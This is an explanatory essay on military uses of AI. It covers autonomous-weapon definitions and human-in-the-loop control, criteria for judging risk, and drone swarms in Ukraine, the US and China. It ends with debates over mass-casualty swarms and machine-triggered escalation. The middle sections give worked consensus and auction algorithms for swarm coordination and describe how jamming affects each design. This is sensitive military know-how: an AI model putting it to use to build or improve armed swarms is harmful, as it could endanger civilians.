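# Drone swarms, nuclear operations and lethal decisions: which military uses of AI are most concerning, and why

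## Which military uses of AI raise concern, and by what measure?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for armed forces that would otherwise require human perception, reasoning or judgement. Most of this work is far removed from weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, lists logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis, cyber operations, decision support and autonomous weapons as military uses of AI in its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, adds wargaming and the forecasting of repairs. It also cites an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023.

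Logistics was an early military use of AI. In the late 1980s the United States developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to work out how to move people and supplies, and the military used it in the 1990s. Maintenance software reads sensor data and repair records to predict which parts will fail. Intelligence analysts use image recognition to search footage they would never have time to watch, and the Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 for this purpose. Staff officers use AI to draft plans and run war games, and navigation software steers vehicles. Closer to the fighting, targeting software finds and ranks targets, and some weapons carry software that selects and strikes them.

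Few people object to military software for supply, repair or navigation. A bad delivery schedule wastes fuel and time, but someone usually notices before anyone gets hurt, and airlines and haulage firms run much the same programs. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper for the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, Scharre (2019) saw "nothing intrinsically concerning" in the militarisation of AI, any more than in the military use of computers or electricity, but he named lethal autonomous weapons and nuclear operations as applications that could do harm. He described drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their behaviour with one another, mostly as useful tools for reconnaissance, resupply and evacuating the wounded, as well as for combat. More recently, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists swarm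 technology among the trends that could erode existing legal limits on the use of force.

Scharre qualified his reassurance with a caution that he expected AI to change war through many ordinary applications, as industrialisation did, rather than as the atomic bomb did. On that view, a use that looks harmless by itself can still contribute to something dangerous. For example, a program that counts lorries for an intelligence analyst can, with little alteration, produce a list of lorries to bomb. Judging such a program requires knowing its place in the process leading to an attack and what a person still does at that stage.

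### The kill chain and the human's place in it

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. They find a target, identify it, track it, attack it and assess the result. In an invented example, rockets are landing on an army's camp from a valley of orchards, and the army sends a surveillance drone to look. An operator watching the video finds a lorry under the trees. She has to identify it, because the tubes on its back could be rocket launchers or irrigation pipes. The lorry drives off, and she tracks it. Her commander considers who else is on the road, decides to attack and gives the order to fire. Afterwards the operator studies the wreck to assess what the missile hit.

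Software can take over any of these steps. It can flag lorry shapes in the video, compare the tubes with stored images to estimate the probability that the lorry is a launcher, follow it along the road, choose the moment to strike, and compare pictures from before and after. An army may hand over one step or all five, with very different consequences. If the software misses the lorry, the rocket attacks continue, but if it mistakes pipes for rockets, the error carries through to the later steps, and the farmer's life depends on whether anyone rechecks the target before the missile is fired.

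A *targeting decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides whether to attack. In the valley, it would put the lorry at the top of a list on the commander's screen. An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. The commander might launch a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, with instructions to hit any rocket launcher in the valley. As the ICRC explains, sensor readings that match a general "target profile", such as a shape or a heat signature, then trigger the strike. The commander cannot know beforehand exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where, so he would find out about the pipes only after the strike.

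Under the ICRC's definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether a person chooses its target, however sophisticated the weapon is. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon because it goes off without anyone choosing the victim. If a person picks what a drone attacks, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if it uses advanced AI to fly itself across a continent. *Target Selection by Machines*, an August 2026 legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, likewise treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition.

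Three phrases describe a person's role in an attack. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, puts "fire and forget" missiles in this category because a person chooses the target, even though the missile then steers itself. With a human *on the loop*, the machine selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. Such a weapon is still autonomous, because it will strike unless that person acts. With the human *out of the loop*, no person can intervene in time, whether because the weapon has no radio link or because the attack is over too quickly.

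Labels such as "in the loop" describe how a system is used better than they describe the system itself. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) objects that a single loitering munition may switch between human-approved and automatic attack as the mission requires. It adds that software which only advises a commander can still shape a decision to kill. Both objections seem right. "In the loop" means that a person gave approval, but it does not specify how much that person knew.

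### Automatic weapons before AI, and a definition still in dispute

Since the 1970s, warships have carried close-in weapon systems, radar-guided guns that can detect an incoming missile and fire on it by themselves, because a crew has only seconds to respond. Active protection systems defend tanks in a similar way. The ICRC counts both as autonomous weapons because they select and engage targets on their own, but they have caused little of the current alarm about such weapons.

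Much of that is due to the conditions in which the weapons are used. According to the ICRC, militaries typically aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars or warships, and mostly use them where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one place, and almost all have an operator who can call off the attack. Objections multiply when those conditions are absent. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC renewed their appeal for regulation and warned that "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" is a "moral red line", Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

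Governments took a long time to agree on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. Some proposed definitions were very narrow. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite an influential one that required a weapon to expand its own capabilities beyond human expectations, which would exclude nearly everything now in service. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still reported that international forums had no agreed definition. That partly changed on 4 September 2026, when a group of government experts adopted a common description by consensus. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries were behind the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

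The description covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a person operating them. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing session, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wanted states to judge a weapon by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. This test deals with the mode-switching munition better than the loop labels do. He also distinguished a particular group of targets from a class of targets. If the commander in the valley picks out three launchers parked together and sends a weapon against those three, people have made the selection. If he sends it against launchers in general, and the weapon works out which objects qualify, it counts as autonomous.

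This is a working description, and states have not bound themselves to it. Türkiye stated for the record that it regards the text as descriptive and creating no new legal obligations. In den Bosch said that the differences among states "have not disappeared" when he presented the result to the committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. National texts still differ, sometimes by a single word. A bill before the U.S. Congress covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets unaided, and the "or" covers far more weapons than the "and" agreed in Geneva. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover them. Comparing two countries' statements about autonomous weapons therefore requires first checking that they refer to the same weapons.

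### Six questions for comparing uses

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon cover a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and none cover a nuclear warning system that only advises, so meeting a definition does not settle how concerning a system is. Six questions give a better basis for comparison, and they apply to both software and weapons.

1. *How many people could one failure kill?* The count has to run per failure and not per shot, because software repeats a mistake until someone stops it. Scharre takes an example from finance: in 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital made erroneous trades at a rate of $2.6 million a second and lost $460 million within 45 minutes.

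2. *Can anyone reverse it?* Stock exchanges contain runaway programs with circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too fast. War has no referee to call time out, as Scharre observes, and an accident that kills another country's soldiers can inflame the public until leaders find it hard to back down. Leaders also change their minds. During the Cuban missile crisis US leaders decided that they would attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba. The Soviets shot one down, and the Americans held back. A machine with the original instruction would have attacked, and no engineer would have found a fault in it.

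3. *How reliable is the system outside test conditions?* AI can fail abruptly when its surroundings differ from its training data, even in ways that a person would think irrelevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model, trained in forests, that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Civilian developers can find such faults by practice: by 2019 the driverless-car company Waymo had covered more than 10 million miles on public roads. Armies have very little data from real wars to test against, and in a real war the enemy will be trying to fool the system. Scharre wrote when each AI system did one narrow task, which is no longer true, but a more general system does not supply the missing wartime data.

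4. *Has a person the time and information to catch an error?* An operator with a veto is no protection if the attack takes two seconds, or if the screen shows only the machine's conclusion. Even with time to spare, people are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led them to doubt it. Scharre cites two incidents in 2003 in which the highly automated US Patriot air-defence system attacked friendly forces while humans were in the loop. He also describes an experiment in which people followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building after hearing that it was broken.

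5. *Does it push rivals to act faster?* If one side's machines respond in seconds, the other side has reason to remove the people who slow down its own. Scharre calls this an arms race in speed, and thinks that it would leave every participant with less control than it wants. Some Chinese military scholars have imagined the end point as a "battlefield singularity", at which events outrun human decisions. Haste does damage in peacetime too, if an army cuts short its testing to field a system before a competitor does.

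6. *How easily does it spread?* Anyone can download capable AI models free of charge, and the Belfer Center group warns that armed militias and terrorist groups can gain from them as well as small states. The hardware matters here as much as the software. A cheap drone is within reach of many groups that could never build a network of early-warning satellites.

All six questions are about danger. They leave out the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person at all. That objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, and it needs a separate argument.

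A program that predicts when helicopter gearboxes will wear out would be a low-concern use. If it misses a fault, a helicopter may crash and kill everyone aboard. That harm is grave but limited, and the air force can ground the rest of the fleet the same day. A false alarm wastes a gearbox. The program may do badly when a squadron moves from a wet climate to a dusty one, but the helicopters fly in peacetime, so engineers soon have records of its errors. The mechanic has hours to decide and can open the casing to check. Rivals don't have to make their own decisions faster because a neighbour's helicopters break down less often. The program resembles a worrying technology only on the last question, because any air force or airline could adopt something like it, but its spread does no harm. The six answers therefore can't simply be added up, since the importance of how easily a system spreads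 depends on whether its failures can kill many people or mostly waste spare parts.

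## How does a drone swarm work, and what can swarms do now?

The word "swarm" refers to cooperation between drones, not to their number, as LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою* (2026) explains. A group of three hundred drones may therefore not be a swarm, even though three drones can form one.

Journalists often call any large drone attack a swarm. Russia sent about 5,300 Shaheds, long-range drones that explode on their targets, against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 alone, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the routine use of "swarm" for such raids. In a plain mass raid, each drone flies its own route to its own target, and if a gun crew shoots one down, no other takes its place.

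A drone light show looks much more coordinated than a swarm, but a designer has worked out every path beforehand, and each drone follows its own path by the clock. If one drops out, it leaves a hole in the picture, whereas drones in a swarm would respond to the loss, perhaps by closing the gap or taking over the missing drone's work. It is seldom possible to tell the difference from a video. The US Navy's LOCUST trials looked like swarming but used choreographed manoeuvres, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026).

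### Reaching agreement with or without a centre

Under central coordination, every drone reports its position, battery level and what its camera has found to one computer, either on the ground or aboard a lead drone. That computer makes a plan for the whole group and sends each drone its part. Under distributed coordination, each drone runs the same program, exchanges messages with the drones in radio range, and works out its own next move without a central computer. Many designs mix the two.

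It is less obvious how the distributed kind can work, since no drone has the whole picture. Engineers took the basic method, called consensus, from computer science, and *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes it as foundational in research on robot teams. Suppose that some drones are flying in different directions and need a common heading. In each round, every drone compares its heading with those of its neighbours, meaning the drones it can hear, and turns part of the way towards them:

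xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + e × Σ (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is the heading of drone i in round t, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and e is a fixed number that sets how far a drone turns. For example, three drones have headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees, e is 1/3, and each drone receives the headings of the other two. The first drone adds a third of (30 + 90) to its heading, the second adds a third of (−30 + 60), and the third adds a third of (−90 − 60). After one round, all three have a heading of 40 degrees.

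Now suppose the drones are linked in a line, so the middle one hears both others but the outer two can't hear each other. The first drone adds a third of 30 and moves to 10. The middle one moves to 40 as before, and the last subtracts a third of 60 and moves to 70. The drones still reach agreement, but more slowly.

| Round | Every drone hears every other | Linked in a line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 30, 90 | 0, 30, 90 |
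| 1 | 40, 40, 40 | 10, 40, 70 |
| 2 | 40, 40, 40 | 20, 40, 60 |
| 3 | 40, 40, 40 | 26.7, 40, 53.3 |

When the drones are linked in a line, all three come within one degree of the common heading of 40 degrees after ten rounds. Both arrangements end at 40 because it is the average of the starting headings. Each two-way link changes the two drones' headings by equal and opposite amounts, so the total never changes. *Collective motion* (2010) shows that this holds for any connected network of this kind.

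*On the reachability and observability of path and cycle graphs* (2011) gives a safe range for e: above zero and below 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has, or 1/2 here. With e = 1 and all three drones in contact, the headings would jump to 120, 60 and −60, twice as far from 40 as they started, and the error would double again every round. The software also has to average compass headings as arrows, because the plain average of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, which points south when both drones are flying roughly north. Drones can use the same rule to agree on a speed, a meeting time or the estimated position of a lost hiker.

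### Dividing the work by bidding

Consensus makes drones do the same thing, but a search requires them to divide the work. They often do this through an auction, in which they bid for tasks. Suppose two drones have to search an orchard and a riverbank. Drone A is 2 km from the orchard and 3 km from the riverbank, and drone B is 1 km from the orchard and 6 km from the riverbank. Choosing independently, both would start with the orchard, since it is nearer.

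*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes how one such auction settles the clash without an auctioneer. Each robot keeps a table of the best bid it has recorded for each task, and a shorter distance makes a higher bid. Both drones first record themselves as the winner of the orchard and broadcast that entry. When A receives B's higher bid, it overwrites its own entry, gives up the orchard and bids for the riverbank. The two drones fly 4 km in total, instead of the 8 km they would fly if the assignments were swapped. A fixed rule breaks ties so that two drones with equal bids don't both claim the same place.

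The method gets harder when tasks affect one another. Once a drone is searching the orchard, for example, it can search the field next door with almost no extra travel. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) reports that a basic auction can give arbitrarily bad results in such cases. More elaborate versions let each drone bid for an ordered bundle of tasks, basing each bid on how much the new task adds to its route. A drone that is outbid for the orchard also gives up the tasks that came after it in its plan, because it calculated those bids on the assumption that it would already be at the orchard.

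### What jamming does to each design

Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with noise. A jammer may block the link between a drone and its operator, the links among drones, or the satellite signals that drones navigate by, and the effect on a swarm depends on its design.

A separately piloted drone depends on its operator's signal throughout the flight. CSIS calls this link a tether, and most drones fall or drift off course when an enemy cuts it. Ukraine's National Guard has responded by using more drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio link to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these now make up 70% of the drones the Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable defeats jamming without any swarming, but each drone still needs a pilot. Light-show drones need no orders in flight, but they can lose their places without satellite positioning.

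A centrally coordinated group of drones depends on one computer. If that computer fails or loses contact with the drones, they all stop receiving new instructions. They may finish the tasks they already have, but nothing reassigns the work of any that are shot down.

Distributed groups fail more gradually. If a jammer cuts the link between the second and third drones in the line above before they start, the first two settle on a heading of 15 degrees while the third carries on at 90. The swarm has split in two, and the rule alone gives neither part a way to detect the split. In an auction, two drones that are out of contact can both record themselves as the winner of the orchard. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes how an Australian team met this problem when its robots explored underground for a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.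 The team wrote rules for resolving conflicting claims when robots regained contact. If jamming cuts every link, each drone does whatever its programmers chose for that case, such as flying home, circling or continuing with its last order, and that choice matters a great deal if the drone is armed.

Drones that fly close together have an advantage because a short radio link is harder to disrupt than a long one back to base. But they can also exchange so much information that they overload their own network. A Ukrainian officer said this had happened to his drones at one stage, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished as *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*.

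### Combat use in Ukraine

Most drone warfare in Ukraine is still labour-intensive. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. It takes three to six people to hit a target with one small drone steered through its onboard camera. A typical mission needs a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor and jamming data, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to decide on the attack.

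Software called Delta helps these crews work together. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it now also takes in drone video, satellite pictures, data from sound detectors and reports that civilians send through chatbots. It keeps drones out of one another's way, helps tell friend from foe and carries messages. CSIS treats Delta as an example of *orchestration software*, which assigns tasks to many unmanned vehicles at once under one or a few operators. But much of what Delta does is coordinate the people who fly the drones, and using it doesn't turn those drones into a swarm.

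Ukrainian forces have also used real, though small, swarms. The Wall Street Journal described this as the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. The software comes from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. An officer whose unit used it said the unit had done so more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown up to eight. The company had tested it with 25. In a common mission, one drone scouts a Russian trench and two others carry small bombs. A person sets the search zone and gives the command to engage. The drones then coordinate to determine which one drops its bomb and when. Three people run such a mission, which the officer said would otherwise take nine.

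The account doesn't make clear whether the operator gives the command before or after seeing the trench. An operator who gives it afterwards has chosen the target and is in the loop, but if the operator gives it beforehand, to take effect when the drones spot something, the group comes close to being an autonomous weapon. Swarmer said that a person ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, likewise describe an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision. They help to develop Swarmer's software, so they have a stake in its reputation. They also say that the software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but they don't say how many involved drones coordinating with one another.

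Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the Journal that the Ukrainian operations fell short of what many people would call a full swarm, in which hundreds of drones react together. Evidence of combat use elsewhere is thinner. Israeli officials told local media in 2021 that their forces had used a swarm to find and attack militants in Gaza, but the military appears to have said little about swarming since. The technology writer David Hambling told Forces News that he had seen no solid evidence for claims about AI-powered Russian swarms, though he found them plausible. Russia's V2U drone can find targets by itself, but that is a different capability from swarming.

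In other Ukrainian projects, one person handles several drones, but there is no clear evidence that the drones coordinate with each other. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a unit called Lasar's Group has put one pilot in charge of a raid by five bomber drones to save manpower. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes cargo flights in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that avoid collisions. The drones fly there without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control only for the last few minutes. According to the ministry, one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

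### American procurement

The United States has put more effort into buying drones and reorganising the offices that buy them than into using swarms in battle. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to quickly field thousands of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. Replicator missed its August 2025 delivery goal. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon dissolved it late that year into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

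DAWG had $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget, and the rest depended on a separate spending bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The request is a poor measure of spending on swarms because it covered all unmanned efforts, including training and upkeep, a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose. Congress had passed neither the annual defence policy bill nor the defence appropriation by 3 September 2026, according to Gettinger's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

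The project closest to swarming is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DAWG, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched it on 13 January 2026 as a contest with up to $100 million in prizes. The software should turn a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for vehicles from any maker, according to DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The guidance for companies, quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, requires it to cope with broken links and to show operators accurately when they have lost contact, "preventing false assumptions of control". Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google withdrew in February, after its entry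 had advanced and the company had held an internal ethics review. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced, but it will publish the results only when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

A new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, is supposed to bring these efforts together, but for now it is a plan with a small team working on it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, and it needs legislation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

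### Demonstrations in the United States and China

The United States has demonstrated drone swarms since at least 2016, when three fighter jets released more than 100 tiny drones. The Pentagon said that they made collective decisions and adjusted their formation in flight. In a test called Swarm Forge on 8 January 2026, a lead drone directed three others, which struck three mock tanks almost simultaneously. The Pentagon said in its video that the lead drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, the company that supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets.

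China has reported larger groups. On 20 January 2026 state television reported a test by the National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones. According to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch 14*, the system used an algorithm to assign tasks and switched drones between scouting, distracting the enemy and striking. Engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group claim that one person can control 96 drones, which can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, thinks progress in China's civilian drone industry makes this somewhat credible. Both accounts rest on Chinese state media, and neither describes how the drones performed against an enemy trying to jam them or shoot them down. Morris and colleagues consider it more significant that drone warfare is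 now part of the Chinese military's annual training requirements.

### Why armies want swarms, and what happens to the operator

Swarms appeal to militaries first because an army can afford to lose cheap drones, while a defender facing many at once may run out of time or ammunition. Swarming software makes each drone more expensive, which is a drawback for Ukraine because it loses so many. But the software can make up for that by letting each crew do more, which helps because Ukraine is short of soldiers.

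Drones also keep people away from danger. CSIS gives the example of an American F-15E that Iranian forces shot down in April 2026 with two people aboard. The rescue involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, an operation nobody would mount for a drone.

Autonomous navigation can keep a drone on course when its control link is jammed. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that it makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. A single drone can carry this software, so the benefit doesn't depend on swarming. Swarming adds the ability to replace losses and share out tasks, but the drones need to keep some contact with one another to do this.

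Having fewer operators also pushes decisions towards the software. If one operator supervises ten drones and each sends her a possible target within the same minute, she has six seconds to judge each one. She could make some drones wait, but they would drain their batteries and might be shot down. So she hands tasks to the software, first flying and route planning, then assigning targets to drones, then timing. If she still can't keep up, she may approve a whole list of targets at once, or approve a zone and a type of target and let the software find the individual targets.

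Existing systems hand different amounts of control to software. The operator of the Ukrainian cargo drones still flies the final approach. In Swarm Forge, a person picked the targets and software arranged the attack. The Orchestrator's guidance includes a sample order to hold position unless "a threat crosses Line Bravo". Soldiers could be given the same order, but here the software would have to judge what counts as a threat, possibly while nobody could reach it by radio.

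CSIS concludes that the lethal decision increasingly lies in the software directing the drones, and that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon should therefore cover that software. Fink and Westlake maintain that AI speeds up the process while a person keeps the critical decision. That is plausible with three drones, but with a hundred it would depend on how many requests reached the operator and how long she spent on each. An army could protect her judgement by limiting how many drones may attack at once, but it would give up some speed. When Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, launched the Orchestrator contest, he asked for both a human who always understands what the system is doing and why, and attacks at a faster tempo that would overwhelm an adversary.

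## Could drone swarms kill on a mass scale or make war more likely?

Mass killing has usually required many people to take part. Software that lets one operator direct many drones reduces the number needed, and weapons that choose their own targets could remove the limit altogether. Critics of drone swarms therefore fear massacres. They also fear that opposing machines could start a fight that nobody ordered, and that leaders will go to war more readily when they risk drones instead of soldiers.

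### Deaths in proportion to the number of drones

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, an executive on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies up to it and sets off a small explosive charge. He promises that a $25 million order will kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use such drones to murder politicians and student activists. Russell told Crowder (2017) in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the production company came up with the sales pitch, but the argument behind the film was his.

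With autonomous weapons, a few people could launch as many as they could buy. Rifles need soldiers, and most of the small attack drones in Ukraine need pilots, so an attacker who wants to use ten thousand of either has to recruit, train and feed thousands of people, some of whom may refuse to take part or reveal the plan.

Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in unmanned weapons, makes a similar case in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He would classify armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, partly because a large enough swarm can kill enough people to meet any definition's threshold. He also considers such swarms inherently unable to tell soldiers from civilians, whereas the film's drones are frighteningly good at telling people apart. Indiscriminate and targeted killing are different dangers, and killing even a few opposition politicians could do enormous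 political damage.

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, dismissed the film as science fiction in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where he worked. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he said the scenario assumes that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence will exist, that governments will fail to keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists will be able to launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

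Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, in an article that bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes at length. They called autonomous weapons "potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction" and pointed out that factories were already mass-producing small drones designed to kill people. Islamic State's budget for 2015, about $2 billion by one estimate, could have bought millions of cheap ones on a black market. They compared defending against drones to defending Britain against German bombing in 1940 and 1941. Few countries have had a stronger motive to stop an air attack, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective. The comparison is a fair warning that needing a defence does not guarantee having one in time, but it is weak evidence about drones, because they carry far less than a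 bomber and a net can stop them.

Scharre (2018) partly conceded the argument in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He expected armed groups to attack with more drones, more autonomy and eventually real swarms, though not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction". By then the two sides largely agreed about what engineers could build. Scharre wrote that their remaining differences had as much to do with politics and human institutions as with science.

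### What the drone war since 2022 adds

The growth in drone supply supports Russell's argument. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 80,000 military surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. In April 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in a year, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. He had reason to exaggerate, and not every drone carries a weapon, but even a tenth of that figure would exceed the ten-year forecast for the whole world.

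*Drones* (DSHR's Blog, 2024) estimates that the war has also made precision strikes ten to a hundred times cheaper, and so affordable for armed groups and even individuals. Choussat (2026) prices a simple attack drone at $500 and attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drone strikes.

The evidence on labour is less favourable to Russell. Most drone strikes in Ukraine still take a crew of several people, so drones kill many people there because many people operate them. Even Swarmer's software only cuts a crew from nine to three, whereas Russell's argument depends on three people doing the work of thousands.

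Defences against drones have helped but have not been enough. Choussat observes that only a few drones get past jammers, microwave weapons, guns, nets and interceptors, but those few do all the damage. That so few get through supports Scharre's point that small drones have countermeasures. The United States has also spent millions of dollars intercepting Shaheds over the Strait of Hormuz, although each Shahed costs only tens of thousands.

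A much larger attack can overwhelm a defence that can run out. Suppose a city has 9,000 interceptors and each stops one drone. If 10,000 drones attack, 1,000 get through. If 20,000 attack, 11,000 get through, so doubling the attack multiplies the number that get through by eleven. At invented prices of $5,000 per interceptor and $500 per drone, the city also spends $45 million to destroy $4.5 million worth of drones. A net can stop the thousandth drone as well as the first, but nobody can put one over a whole city. Jamming can also affect many drones at once, but cutting an operator's signal does nothing to a drone that doesn't need an operator.

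Maas and colleagues ask whether swarms could meet a demanding threshold, killing at least a million people across several regions of the world. They discuss a calculation by Aguirre, one of Russell's co-authors. If a drone costs $100 and half of the drones fail, 100,000 casualties require 200,000 drones, or $20 million. He doubles this to $40 million to cover delivery. Estimates for a single North Korean nuclear warhead run from $18 million to $53 million, so a swarm at that price would be competitive with nuclear weapons. But at Choussat's $500 per drone, the total rises to $200 million, and that price doesn't include the ability to hunt for people unaided. The calculation also assumes that defenders and malfunctions together stop only half of the drones.

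Size is another obstacle. The World Economic Forum (2022) reported that a fully autonomous drone had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry enough computing and battery power. It expected special-purpose chips to shrink such drones to a few centimetres, small enough for a million to fit in a shipping container. Maas and colleagues doubt that drones that small could do much beyond reconnaissance, because they could carry so little energy and weight.

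Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms could in principle inflict mass casualties on a city, but are unlikely to kill a million people in the near future. Kallenborn, whom they quote, compares the possible toll to those of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Both judgements seem reasonable for a state that spent years preparing, although no drone attack so far has come close to that toll. A state with those resources already has bombs and artillery that can destroy a city. Unlike those weapons, autonomous swarms would need few willing participants and could spare some people while killing others. Repression and genocide, which Maas and colleagues say researchers have neglected, may therefore deserve more attention than a surprise attack on a foreign capital.

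### Machines that provoke each other

Swarms could also do great harm by starting a war that people then fight with all their other weapons. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with unmanned boats. Each navy has programmed its boats to send one more vessel to any encounter than the other side has there, so when two boats meet, more keep arriving until the strait is crowded. Each has also programmed its boats to fire if an attack seems to have begun, because a boat that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. If one boat's software then mistakes sunlight flashing off a wet deck for a missile launch, that boat will fire, and the other side's boats will fire back.

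Each rule looks prudent by itself, and each navy may have tested its own software thoroughly, but neither could test the two together because navies don't share their weapons-control software with rivals. Altmann and Sauer (2017) centre their argument on this problem in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. If opposing swarms operate close together in a crisis, their software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack. A glint, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could set off an exchange of fire before anyone understands what has happened.

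Rules that are harmless on their own can combine badly, as a case from commerce shows. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. To illustrate with invented percentages, if one program always charges 25% more than its rival, and the rival always charges 1% less than the first, a $50 book will cost more than $20 million after 61 rounds without either program malfunctioning. In the real case nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually noticed.

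The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did more damage. High-speed trading programs played an essential part in a sudden collapse of American share prices, which continued until circuit breakers suspended trading. Writers on military AI now use the term "flash wars", which also appears in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*.

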